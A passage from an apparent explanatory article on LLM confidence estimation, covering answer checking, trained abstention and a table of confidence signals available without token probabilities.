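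Code can be checked by running tests. A factual answer can be checked by searching for a source that states it, but this helps only if the source is reliable and addresses the question. For mathematics, *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) compares a solution in words with a program that computes the answer, and can stop after two samples if they match. The program guards against arithmetic errors, but the same model wrote both solutions, so a misreading of the question could go undetected.

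Training a model to decline is another option, but it may help less than it appears to. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the trained models' apparent advantage over a simple confidence threshold came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to decline.

### When the provider hides probabilities

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that most deployed models don't expose token probabilities. The table shows which signals a user can still get.

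| Signal | Available without token probabilities? | Extra work for each new question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Yes | Several answers |
| Probability of the answer text | No | None |
| Stated confidence | Yes | A few tokens, or a second call |
| P(True) | Only roughly, by asking for the verdict several times and counting | One call, or several without probabilities |
| Confidence learned from pairs | Yes, if a separate open model reads the question and answer | One pass through the separate model |
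| Tests, programs or sources | Yes | Depends on the check |

Zollo and colleagues tried the version with a separate model and got almost the same results as with the main model's internal state. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) aims to combine several such scores into one confidence estimate without needing more access than the scores themselves require. Vote share is a sensible first signal to try, and an outside check is worth adding where unanimous answers to the labelled questions are still wrong too often.
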